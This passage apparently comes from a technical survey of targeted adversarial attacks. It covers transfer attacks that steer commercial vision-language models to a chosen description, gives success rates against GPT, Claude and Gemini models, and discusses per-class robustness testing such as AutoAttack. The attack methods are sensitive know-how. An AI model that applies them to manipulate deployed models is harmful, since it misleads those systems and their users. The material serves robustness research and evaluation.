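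*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) presents an attack designed to save queries at the start of the search, where HopSkipJump makes slow progress. While the image is still far from the original, the target's region is wide, so the attack can move a long way without information about the shape of the border. At this stage, the method therefore uses edges in the images to guide its changes and makes no queries to estimate gradients. A method such as HopSkipJump can take over once the region narrows. Given such newer methods, the query counts from 2018 and 2019 are better read as upper limits on the number of queries a targeted attack on the same networks now needs.

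## Steering vision-language models to a chosen description

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words, so no single logit corresponds to a description such as "a dog on a beach". An attacker with full access could lower the cross-entropy of the chosen words one after another. Attackers don't have that access to commercial models, so most attacks on these models use transfer from an image encoder that anyone can download.

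A vision-language model's encoder turns the image into numbers, and a language model writes text from them. Many developers build on a published encoder such as CLIP. If a perturbation makes an encoder's output for a photograph of a cat resemble its output for a photograph of a dog, the language model may well describe a dog.

### Similarity in place of a logit

The list of numbers that an encoder outputs for an image or a text is its embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is

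$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|_2\, \|b\|_2}.$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors, not on their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

Write $f$ for an open image encoder and $x_t$ for a picture of what the attacker wants the model to describe. The basic attack solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \cos\big(f(x + \delta),\, f(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon.$$

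The attacker can target a caption $c$ instead of an image by replacing $f(x_t)$ with $g(c)$, where $g$ is a text encoder that shares the image encoder's embedding space.

Aiming at a caption is the same as raising a logit when CLIP acts as a classifier. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions to predict which belong together. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with the embedding of a short text for each class. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the logit of class $c$ as

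$$z_c = 100 \cos\big(f(x),\, g(c)\big),$$

and softmax turns these logits into probabilities as usual. If an image has a similarity of 0.25 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.20 with "a photo of a truck", the logits are 25 and 20, and the cat gets 99.3% of the probability. Raising the truck's similarity to 0.26 is enough to give the truck 73%.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, points out that the text embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier. The raw logit loss and Weng and colleagues' angle loss, which ignores the length of the features, are therefore the same here, apart from the factor of 100. If the target is a picture, its embedding replaces the weight vector, as if one example defined the class. The objective also shares the raw logit loss's weakness of ignoring how similar the image is to everything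 else.

### A target caption or a target picture

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of target in an attack now known as AttackVLM. They took photographs from ImageNet and gave each a random caption from another collection as its target. They then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a target picture for each caption. The attack ran for 100 steps on open encoders such as CLIP and could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

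On the encoder under attack, photographs altered to match the target caption were far more similar to it than a generated picture of the right subject was. With one version of CLIP, unaltered photographs had an average similarity of 0.14 with their target captions, and the generated pictures had 0.31. Photographs altered to match the target picture reached 0.30, while those altered to match the caption reached 0.57.

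That advantage disappeared on other models. Zhao, Pang and colleagues asked six open models what each image showed and used CLIP's text encoders to compare the answer with the target caption. The average similarities were:

| Model | Unaltered image | Aimed at caption | Aimed at picture | Aimed at picture, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
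| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

(The caption results for BLIP and BLIP-2 agree to three decimals under all five text encoders, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.)

The paper calls the success rate of transfer alone high, but its figures are average similarities, and unrelated answers already score about 0.4. Transfer alone barely changed the answers of LLaVA and Img2Prompt. BLIP scored high, but this may be because it was also one of the source models.

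The last column adds a query attack. It estimates a gradient from 100 random changes to the image, much as Ilyas and colleagues did, but scores each change by how similar the model's answer is to the target caption. A written answer helps the attacker more than a bare label does, because the answer can get closer to the target caption before matching it.

### Random crops and three encoders

AttackVLM hardly worked on commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, ran it with a budget of 16, and it succeeded on 2% of images against GPT-4o and on none against Gemini 2.0. Their own method, M-Attack, keeps the target picture and makes two changes. At each step, it crops the altered image at random to between half and all of its area and enlarges the crop to full size. It also averages the similarity over three CLIP encoders:

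$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{v,\,v'}\Big[\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \cos\big(f_j(v(x+\delta)),\, f_j(v'(x_t))\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are the random crops of the two images. The attack takes 300 signed steps, usually of one unit each, with a budget of 16.

Cropping the altered image matters much more than cropping the target. Without any crops, the attack made the two whole images most similar on the source encoders but succeeded least often on the commercial models. As with AttackVLM's captions, a better score on the source encoder went with worse transfer. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that crops force each region of the image to carry recognisable detail from the target, whereas the perturbations of failed attacks looked like uniform noise.

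The three encoders contribute differently. Leaving out ViT-B/32, the encoder with the largest patches, lowered the success rate from 26% to 3% against Claude 3.5 but only from 95% to 91% against GPT-4o. Leaving out the largest encoder lowered the success rate against GPT-4o from 95% to 66%.

In a test on 100 images, the attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4.5, 95% against GPT-4o and 94% against o1, consistent with the claim of over 90% in the paper's subtitle. The rate was 78% against Gemini 2.0, 37% against Claude 3.7 and 29% against Claude 3.5. With a smaller budget of 8 out of 255, the rate was still 82% against GPT-4o, but only 46% against Gemini 2.0 and 5% against Claude 3.5.

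### What counts as the chosen description

These percentages depend on how similar two text descriptions are judged to be. In M-Attack's main test, the commercial model describes both the altered image and the target picture, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack counts as successful if the rating is above 0.3. But the instructions to GPT-4o define 0.3 to 0.5 as "Related but not highly similar", with the same general theme, while descriptions of the same subject start at 0.5.

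Li, Zhao and colleagues also report what happens at stricter thresholds, on 1,000 images:

| Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Even at a threshold of 0.3, the rate for GPT-4o is below 90% on this larger set. About a quarter of its descriptions scored between 0.3 and 0.4, so the headline figure relies heavily on loose matches.

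For their other measure, people listed several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and GPT-4o looked for those words or their synonyms in the description. When GPT-4o was also the model under attack, 82% of descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 54% matched at least half and 13% matched all of them. The attack usually conveys the main subject of the target picture but rarely the whole scene.

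Most later papers use a threshold of 0.5. Chance agreement seems to matter little at that threshold, because some older attacks succeed less than 1% of the time under the same test. But success rates are much lower at a threshold of 0.9, where the strongest attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reached only 3.8% on GPT-5.4 and 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6.

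These rates aren't comparable with targeted success rates on ImageNet. An attack on ImageNet succeeds only if the classifier ranks one exact class above the 999 others, including the true one. The judge here is instructed not to penalise extra information that doesn't contradict the other text, so a description can count as a success while still mentioning what the original photograph shows. If the target picture shows a husky, the description "a dog" might also count, but it wouldn't on ImageNet. With a high threshold, however, the description has to match a whole scene, which is more than a class label contains.

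### Later attacks

Several successors to M-Attack keep its basic objective but change what they compare. FOA-Attack (2025) also matches the embeddings of individual patches. M-Attack-V2 (2026) uses several crops per step and additional targets. MPCAttack (2026) adds text to the comparison, along with encoders trained in other ways.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, introduced O-Attack, which uses the last several layers of each encoder instead of only the final one. It also switches off random parts of the encoders during the attack, so that the perturbation can't rely on one exact set of features. Its loss is

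$$-\mu_v + \lambda_v \sigma_v^2 + \alpha\big(-\mu_t + \lambda_t \sigma_t^2\big),$$

where $\mu_v$ is the average similarity to the target picture over all encoders and crops, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of those similarities. The constants $\lambda_v$, $\lambda_t$ and $\alpha$ set the weights of the terms. Similarities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but the variance penalty favours the even set.

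The terms with subscript $t$ do the same for text, where each score is the similarity to a caption of the target minus the similarity to a caption of the original. On CLIP's final layer, this score equals the target's logit minus the true description's logit, divided by 100, so the attack now also lowers the logit of one competitor, the true description. A caption therefore seems useful alongside a target picture, even though attacks using only a caption transferred poorly in AttackVLM.

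Nie and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images with a budget of 16, 300 steps and a threshold of 0.5:

| Attack | Open encoders | GPT-5.4 | Average of ten recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Three CLIP | 29.1% | 36.2% |
| FOA-Attack | Three CLIP | 35.0% | 44.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Four CLIP | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| MPCAttack | Three CLIP, two others | 43.5% | 64.6% |
| O-Attack | Three CLIP | 77.2% | 77.1% |

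With the same three encoders, O-Attack succeeds about twice as often as M-Attack, so the objective matters more here than it did in most of the ImageNet comparisons. On six of the ten models, O-Attack's average success rate was 47.7% with a budget of 8, 67.3% with 12, and 81.4% with 16.

Nie and colleagues also argue that more reasoning by the model can strengthen the attack, citing a rise in success against GPT-5.5 from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort. If that test used 100 images, as the whole percentages suggest, the difference is six images and could easily be chance. In another test, O-Attack lowered six models' accuracy on questions about the original images from 60.7% to 16.1%. This is an untargeted result, because it measures how often the answers are wrong, not whether they fit the target picture.

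*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest of these attacks, IAU-FOA, which extends FOA-Attack. It groups each image's patches into ten clusters and matches the altered image's clusters to the target's so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, giving less weight to clusters without a good match. It also computes each gradient on five copies with different brightness and colour balance. Leaving out the patch matching lowered the average success rate by 16 points. Leaving out the five copies lowered it by 18, even though Li, Zhao and colleagues had found colour changes a poor substitute for crops.

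Those two figures come from 100 pairs of images, which were easier than the full set. Against the same six commercial models, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on the 100 pairs and 75.0% on all 1,000. M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack also did about 10 points better on the smaller set. The choice of images can therefore account for part of the difference between two published rates.

It is unclear whether O-Attack or IAU-FOA is stronger, because neither paper tests the other's attack. Their figures for older attacks also differ. On GPT-5.4, M-Attack-V2 reached 46.5% in Nie and colleagues' test and 38.3% in Jia and colleagues', although both used 1,000 images and the same budget.

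### Which 2026 models researchers have tested

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues ran three attacks on five models that were then new. The table sets three of the five beside earlier models from the same companies:

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
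| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The results for the other two, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, were 55.7% and 59.6% under IAU-FOA. The newer GPT and Claude models resisted all three attacks somewhat better than their predecessors, while the newer Gemini model did slightly worse.

The ranking of companies by how often an attack succeeds against their models can change between tests. At a threshold of 0.5, M-Attack succeeded on 61.4% of images against GPT-4o and 5.5% against Claude 3.5. In Nie and colleagues' test of the same attack, the success rate was 29.1% against GPT-5.4 and 42.8% against Claude 4.6. The papers don't establish why, since the companies don't publish how their image encoders work.

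Simple filters weaken the attack but don't stop it. On the easier 100 pairs, saving the images as JPEGs lowered IAU-FOA's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%.

Other 2026 papers cover more models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 76.5% on Claude 4.7, and Nie and colleagues' ten models include Grok 4.3 (85.7% under O-Attack), Qwen 3.5 (83.2%) and Kimi K2.5 (79.7%). *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) claims to be the first study of targeted perturbations that work on many images against closed models. None of these papers reports results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, all of which appeared after Jia and colleagues' August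 tests.

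## Testing a defence by trying every wrong class

Evaluators often test a defence by running a targeted attack towards each wrong class in turn, even though any wrong label usually counts as a failure. They do this because a single untargeted search can miss errors that lie within the perturbation budget.

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. An image counts as correct whenever the attack fails, even if a better attack would have succeeded. Suppose a network correctly labels all 1,000 test images, and adversarial examples exist within the budget for 500 of them. If the attack finds only 400, the measured robust accuracy is 60%, although the true figure is 50%. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

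### When a higher loss is not an error

The standard untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the true class. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, gives an example in which this loss ranks a correct output above an error. With 1,000 classes, suppose the attacker can produce either of these outputs within the budget:

| | True class | One wrong class | Each other class | Loss of the true class | Label |
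|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.0011 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 6.81 | Correct |
| Output B | 0.4999 | 0.5001 | 0 | 0.69 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximizes the loss chooses A, because its loss is about ten times higher than B's. But A is a nearly uniform output in which the true class still has the highest probability, so the attack fails. The problem gets worse with more classes, because the loss of a nearly uniform output grows without limit while B's loss stays at about 0.69.

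This is the most extreme case possible, because the losses of the two outputs are at opposite ends of the range where loss alone doesn't determine the label, from 0.69 to 6.91. The example doesn't show how often real attacks go wrong this way, and an attack that checks the label after every step may find an error on its way to A.

The problem disappears if the attacker maximizes a wrong class's lead over the true class, $z_t - z_y$. In output A, the largest such lead is about −0.095, and in output B it is about +0.0004, so the attacker now chooses B. Robey proves that this works in general. An adversarial example exists within the budget exactly when the following quantity is positive (ignoring ties):

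$$\max_{t \neq y}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \big[z_t(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

The attacker can therefore run one search per wrong class and keep the image with the largest lead. Each search may still miss the largest lead for its class, but that lead is the right quantity to maximize.

This objective compares the target class only with the true class. That is enough when any error counts, because a search that misses its target and ends in a third class has still found an error.

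### One search for each wrong class

An attacker could also run a single search that uses the largest lead at each step as its loss. This is the untargeted margin loss, and it also ranks output B above output A. But a single search can follow an unpromising class and get stuck, which is why the attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class.

Suppose an image consists of one number, which the attacker may change by up to 1 in either direction. Changing it by $\delta$ gives the first wrong class a lead of $0.9\delta - 1$ over the true class and the second a lead of $-1.1\delta - 1$. The first wrong class cannot overtake the true class, because its lead is at most −0.1, at $\delta = 1$. The second reaches a lead of 0.1 at $\delta = -1$, so the classifier gets the image wrong.

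An attack on the margin increases whichever lead is larger at its starting point. From any positive $\delta$, it climbs to $\delta = 1$ and stops at an image that the model labels correctly. Attacks from random starting points fail this way half the time, so two attempts have a 75% chance of success. One attempt per wrong class always succeeds, because the search aimed at the second class moves towards $\delta = -1$ from any starting point.

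*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses an example of this kind to motivate its MultiTargeted attack. The attack is ordinary projected gradient descent, except that each restart maximizes $z_t - z_y$ for a different wrong class $t$. When there are too many classes to try, it targets only those with the highest logits.

For a linear model, one restart per wrong class is certain to find the best attack if the set of allowed images is convex, as it is under the usual distance limits. The difference between two logits is linear, so a search that maximises it can't get stuck on a lower peak. The margin is the largest of several such differences, so it can have more than one peak.

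Gowal and colleagues tested this on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two restarts, the ordinary attack found an error in 96.2% of the cases where one existed. The rate was 100% when both wrong classes were within reach, but 92.4% when only one was. A good defence leaves few wrong classes within reach, so the ordinary attack is least reliable for testing good defences.

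Neural networks aren't linear, but adversarial training tends to make them nearly so close to the training images. Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with the best ordinary attack they could tune, using the same number of gradients for both. The accuracies left on three adversarially trained networks were:

| Network | Ordinary attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, by Madry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
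| CIFAR-10, by Zhang and colleagues | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, by Madry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are small, but the ordinary attack didn't match them even with extra restarts. On the first network, MultiTargeted with one restart per class did better than the ordinary attack with hundreds of restarts. On MNIST, the ordinary attack did slightly better. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network is far from linear near its images, so more restarts with one loss help more than changing the loss.

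Searching for each wrong class separately can also change how two defences compare. On ImageNet, a network with extra "denoising" layers appeared more robust than the same network without them under an ordinary attack, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

### A loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built targeted searches into AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. One of its main parts is a new loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). If $z_{(1)} \geq z_{(2)} \geq \dots$ are the logits in decreasing order, the untargeted form is

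$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The attack maximizes this loss. It lies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and becomes positive once the label is wrong.

For the three-class example's logits of 6, 1 and 3, the numerator is 6 − 3 = 3 and the denominator is 6 − 1 = 5, so the loss is −0.6. Adding 5 to every logit or multiplying every logit by 100 has these effects:

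| Logits | Cross-entropy of the true class | Largest lead over the true class | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 3 | 0.055 | −3 | −3/5 = −0.6 |
| 11, 6, 8 | 0.055 | −3 | −3/5 = −0.6 |
| 600, 100, 300 | Below $10^{-130}$ | −300 | −300/500 = −0.6 |

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every logit by the same positive constant leaves their ratio unchanged. Neither change affects the predicted labels, so neither should affect a test of the model. But in the last row, cross-entropy and its gradient round to zero, and this same weakness made defensive distillation look effective.

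The targeted form replaces the strongest competitor with a chosen class $t$ and changes the denominator:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

Without the new denominator, the loss would always be −1 when the true class had the largest logit and the target the third-largest, because the numerator and denominator would both be $z_y - z_t$. Adding a fourth class with a logit of 0 to the example gives −(6 − 1)/(6 − 0.5), or about −0.91. Adding 5 to every logit gives −(11 − 6)/(11 − 5.5), which is the same value.

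AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- an untargeted attack on cross-entropy
- a targeted attack on the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores
- a targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, aimed at nine classes in the same way
- Square Attack, the random search described earlier, with 5,000 queries

An image counts as correctly labelled only if all four attacks fail. The attacks on cross-entropy and DLR start with large steps. They check their progress at set points, and if too few recent steps have raised the loss, they halve the step size and return to the best image so far.

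### How much the loss and the targeting each contribute

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the defence's own paper reported for all but one network, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks.

No single attack was the best on every network, so they also recorded each attack's largest shortfall from the best one. This was under 12 points for targeted DLR, compared with 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy. They credit the new DLR loss, but the result for targeted DLR also reflects the choice of targets.

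Their other results make it possible to roughly separate the two. The table below gives the remaining accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks from Madry and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, Kim and Wang, and Zhang and Xu.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 44.8% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.7% | 44.5% | 41.2% | 40.2% |
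| Pang and colleagues | 89.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kim and Wang | 56.6% | 48.4% | 35.9% | 34.2% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.4% | 49.4% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

On Pang and colleagues' network, changing the loss accounts for almost all the difference. On Kim and Wang's network, targeting separate classes lowers accuracy by another 12.5 points, more than changing the loss did. The attacks all perform similarly on Madry and colleagues' network, though cross-entropy works better there than untargeted DLR.

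Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form of DLR found more errors than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons. The median gain on the 24 CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255 was about 2.8 points. Part of this may come from extra computation, because the targeted form used nine runs and the untargeted form used five. Gowal and colleagues gave both forms equal computation and found a smaller advantage for targeting on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the targeted form did worse on six of nine networks, which is consistent with Gowal and colleagues' MNIST result.

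The ratio in DLR may matter less than avoiding cross-entropy. In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 networks, their adaptive attack left an average accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the untargeted margin loss and 48.5% with untargeted DLR. On individual networks, though, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, found the opposite for targeted searches. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the plain difference $z_t - z_y$ caused 5,219 errors and targeted DLR caused 5,078. The test used an ordinary adversarially trained network, where an extreme logit scale is unlikely to be a problem. A signed step also ignores any constant factor in the loss, so the plain difference already has much of DLR's protection against rescaling.

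*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) finds that the margin loss is the most reliable on average, though cross-entropy beats it on some networks. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss or DLR within one run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 and 1.39 points on average.

### Choosing which classes to try

Trying every wrong class takes 9 searches per image on CIFAR-10 but 999 on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues avoid most of these searches in their minimum-margin attack. They rank the wrong classes by the probability the model gives them on the original image, attack only the top three or five, and stop as soon as one search succeeds.

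The wrong classes to which the model assigns high probability are usually the easiest to reach. On CIFAR-10, the attack with three targets kept 99.1% of the performance of trying all nine, in about a third of the time. On CIFAR-100, it kept 99.5% in 3% of the time.

Gao and colleagues report results comparable to AutoAttack's in 3% of its running time. Their three-target attack reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 46.7%, compared with 46.4% for AutoAttack. A slower version with nine targets and 100 steps per target reduced it to 46.1%. The short attack is good enough to follow a network's progress during training, but the longer one is needed to compare published defences that differ by half a point.

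Robey's attack, BETA, also runs one search per class. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, its results with 30 steps per class came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack's. AutoAttack's targeted DLR component, limited to 30 steps, did as well or very slightly better on all nine, so the result supports per-class searches in general more than it supports BETA.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A targeted test can still be far too weak. In 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that also pushes a network to give similar logits to an image and its attacked version. The training loss is

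$$J(x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(z(x),\, z(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two lists of logits and $\lambda$ sets its weight. They claimed that an ImageNet network trained this way labelled 27.9% of images correctly under white-box targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. Their figure for standard adversarial training was 1.5%.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the networks that the defence's creators had released. They kept the same budget and also gave each image a random target class. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the target class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

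The weaker attack had used too few steps. The released evaluation code ran 20 by default, and raising this to 100 lowered the accuracy considerably. Engstrom and colleagues then ran their own version for up to 1,000 steps or until it converged. Their plots show that the defence sometimes made the loss near an image lower and bumpier, which slowed the attack's gradient steps, but the attack still succeeded when given enough of them.

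The creators accepted the result for the released networks but said the 27.9% came from other, unreleased networks. The re-evaluation therefore doesn't directly test the networks behind the original claim.

Engstrom and colleagues also object to the original choice of test, an attack towards one random class. Reaching a random target is harder than causing any error, so success is impressive for an attacker, but this also makes the test easier for a defence. This defence failed it, and even a pass would have been weak evidence that it could resist attacks towards the other 998 wrong classes.

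### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences, but networks trained this way are still much less accurate under attack than on ordinary images. In Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation, the best CIFAR-10 network kept 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. In 2024, Robey compared leading networks from RobustBench, a public ranking that relies on AutoAttack, and the best kept 70.7%. Later networks may have done better.

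Per-class attacks can also supply the images for adversarial training. Gao and colleagues trained one network on images from an ordinary attack and another on images from their three-target attack. Under a version of AutoAttack with more targeted searches, the network trained on the three-target attack kept 47.1% accuracy, and the other kept 46.1%. Robey found that training with BETA mainly prevented robustness from declining late in training. With ten attack steps, the final network kept 44.1% accuracy under the adaptive attack from AutoAttack, compared with 42.6% for ordinary adversarial training. When he picked each method's best network from the whole run, both kept about 44.3%. BETA requires one search per class for every training image.

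In tests by Weng and colleagues, almost no targeted attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to two adversarially trained Inception networks. This result is harder to interpret because attacks from ResNet-50 also transfer poorly to undefended Inception-v3, so some of the resistance probably does not come from the defence. Li and colleagues had more success against adversarially trained networks by attacking five source models at once, which suggests that a test with only one source model is weak.

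Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network is a further reason for caution, because it withstood one-step attacks but not iterated ones. A network with a low transfer rate could be robust, or a white-box attack could still break it almost every time. To find out which is true of the two Inception networks, an evaluator would have to attack them directly, with enough steps and a separate search for each likely wrong class.

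## What a targeted success rate says about a model

A targeted success rate is the share of attacked images that a model labels as the target class. The rate depends on that model, but also on the source model, the images, the choice of targets and the rule for counting a success.

### Four measurements of one attack

Zhao and colleagues, Weng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues all ran the raw logit loss on ResNet-50 for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255. So did Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. Their targeted success rates on three other networks were:

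| Test | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |
| Weng and colleagues | 71.8% | 62.4% | 10.9% |
| Springer and colleagues | 77.9% | 40.0% | 43.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | not tested | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The first two tests agree because they used the same code and images. Springer and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet's validation set, chose their own targets, and probably tested different trained copies of the networks. Wang and colleagues left out random resizing and shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels.

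Zhao and colleagues suggested that Inception-v3 resists transfer because of its heavily engineered design. But in Springer and colleagues' test, Inception-v3 was slightly easier to attack than VGG-16, so its resistance may come partly from one set of trained weights or from the images rather than from the design.

Even a network's name doesn't fully identify it. Wang and colleagues point out that the standard published weights for the ResNet family have changed, and that the newer ones are more robust.

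All four tests used the same budget and number of steps. Zhao and colleagues showed that changing either has a large effect on the success rate, by testing at 20 and 300 steps and at budgets of 8 and 16. They also argue that limiting the steps is unrealistic, because nothing stops a real attacker from running the attack for longer.

Two attacks with the same L-infinity budget can change an image by different amounts. A one-step attack moves almost every value by the full budget, while an iterated attack changes many of them by less. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* found that untargeted attacks transfer better when the L2 size of the change is larger. This partly explains why one-step attacks had a reputation for transferring better than iterated ones. With enough steps, though, the iterated attack transferred better.

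### Near and distant targets

Most transfer tests use one assigned or random target per image. Zhao and colleagues chose targets by their rank in the model's predictions for the original image, where the second-ranked class is the most likely wrong class and the 1,000th is the least likely. Weng and colleagues later repeated the test with attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

| Test | Loss | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th |
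|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cross-entropy | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 25.1% |
| Original | Poincaré and triplet | 82.6% | 77.6% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 49.1% | 38.2% |
| Original | Raw logit | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 65.1% | 52.8% |
| Repeat | Cross-entropy | 77.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 7.0% |
| Repeat | Raw logit | 83.7% | 83.2% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 52.4% |
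| Repeat | Temperature 5 | 91.3% | 88.7% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 58.8% |
| Repeat | Temperature 10 | 89.0% | 87.8% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 62.5% |

In the original test, cross-entropy beats the raw logit loss by 6 points when the target is the second-ranked class and trails it by 28 when the target is the last-ranked class. A researcher could therefore make either loss look better by choosing the targets. If a test used only these two ranks, cross-entropy would score higher overall whenever more than 82% of the targets were second-ranked.

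This reversal disappears in the repeat. The raw logit results are within 2 points of the originals at every rank, but cross-entropy does much worse than before and trails throughout. Weng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

One check is to compare each loss's results by rank with its result on the competition's assigned targets. If those targets are spread evenly over the ranks, the two should be close. Joining the six ranks with straight lines gives these averages:

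| Test | Loss | Average over ranks | Assigned targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cross-entropy | 45% | 42.6% |
| Original | Raw logit | 70% | 72.5% |
| Repeat | Cross-entropy | 25% | 42.7% |
| Repeat | Raw logit | 70% | 71.8% |
| Repeat | Temperature 5 | 74% | 77.8% |
| Repeat | Gap between the two largest logits | 52% | 76.5% |

Two results in the repeat don't fit, those for cross-entropy and for the method that divides the logits by the gap between the largest two. Stopping too early would explain the cross-entropy figure, since that loss reached 27% on the assigned targets after 20 steps, but it would also have lowered the raw logit result. Rounding error could affect cross-entropy but not the gap method, which keeps the target's probability below 0.74. The cause is unknown, and the original 25.1% is a safer figure for the last rank than the repeat's 7.0%.

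The choice of target still changes which temperature does better in a closer comparison within the repeat. A temperature of 5 beats a temperature of 10 by 2.3 points when the target is the second-ranked class, but loses to it by 3.7 points when the target is the last-ranked class.

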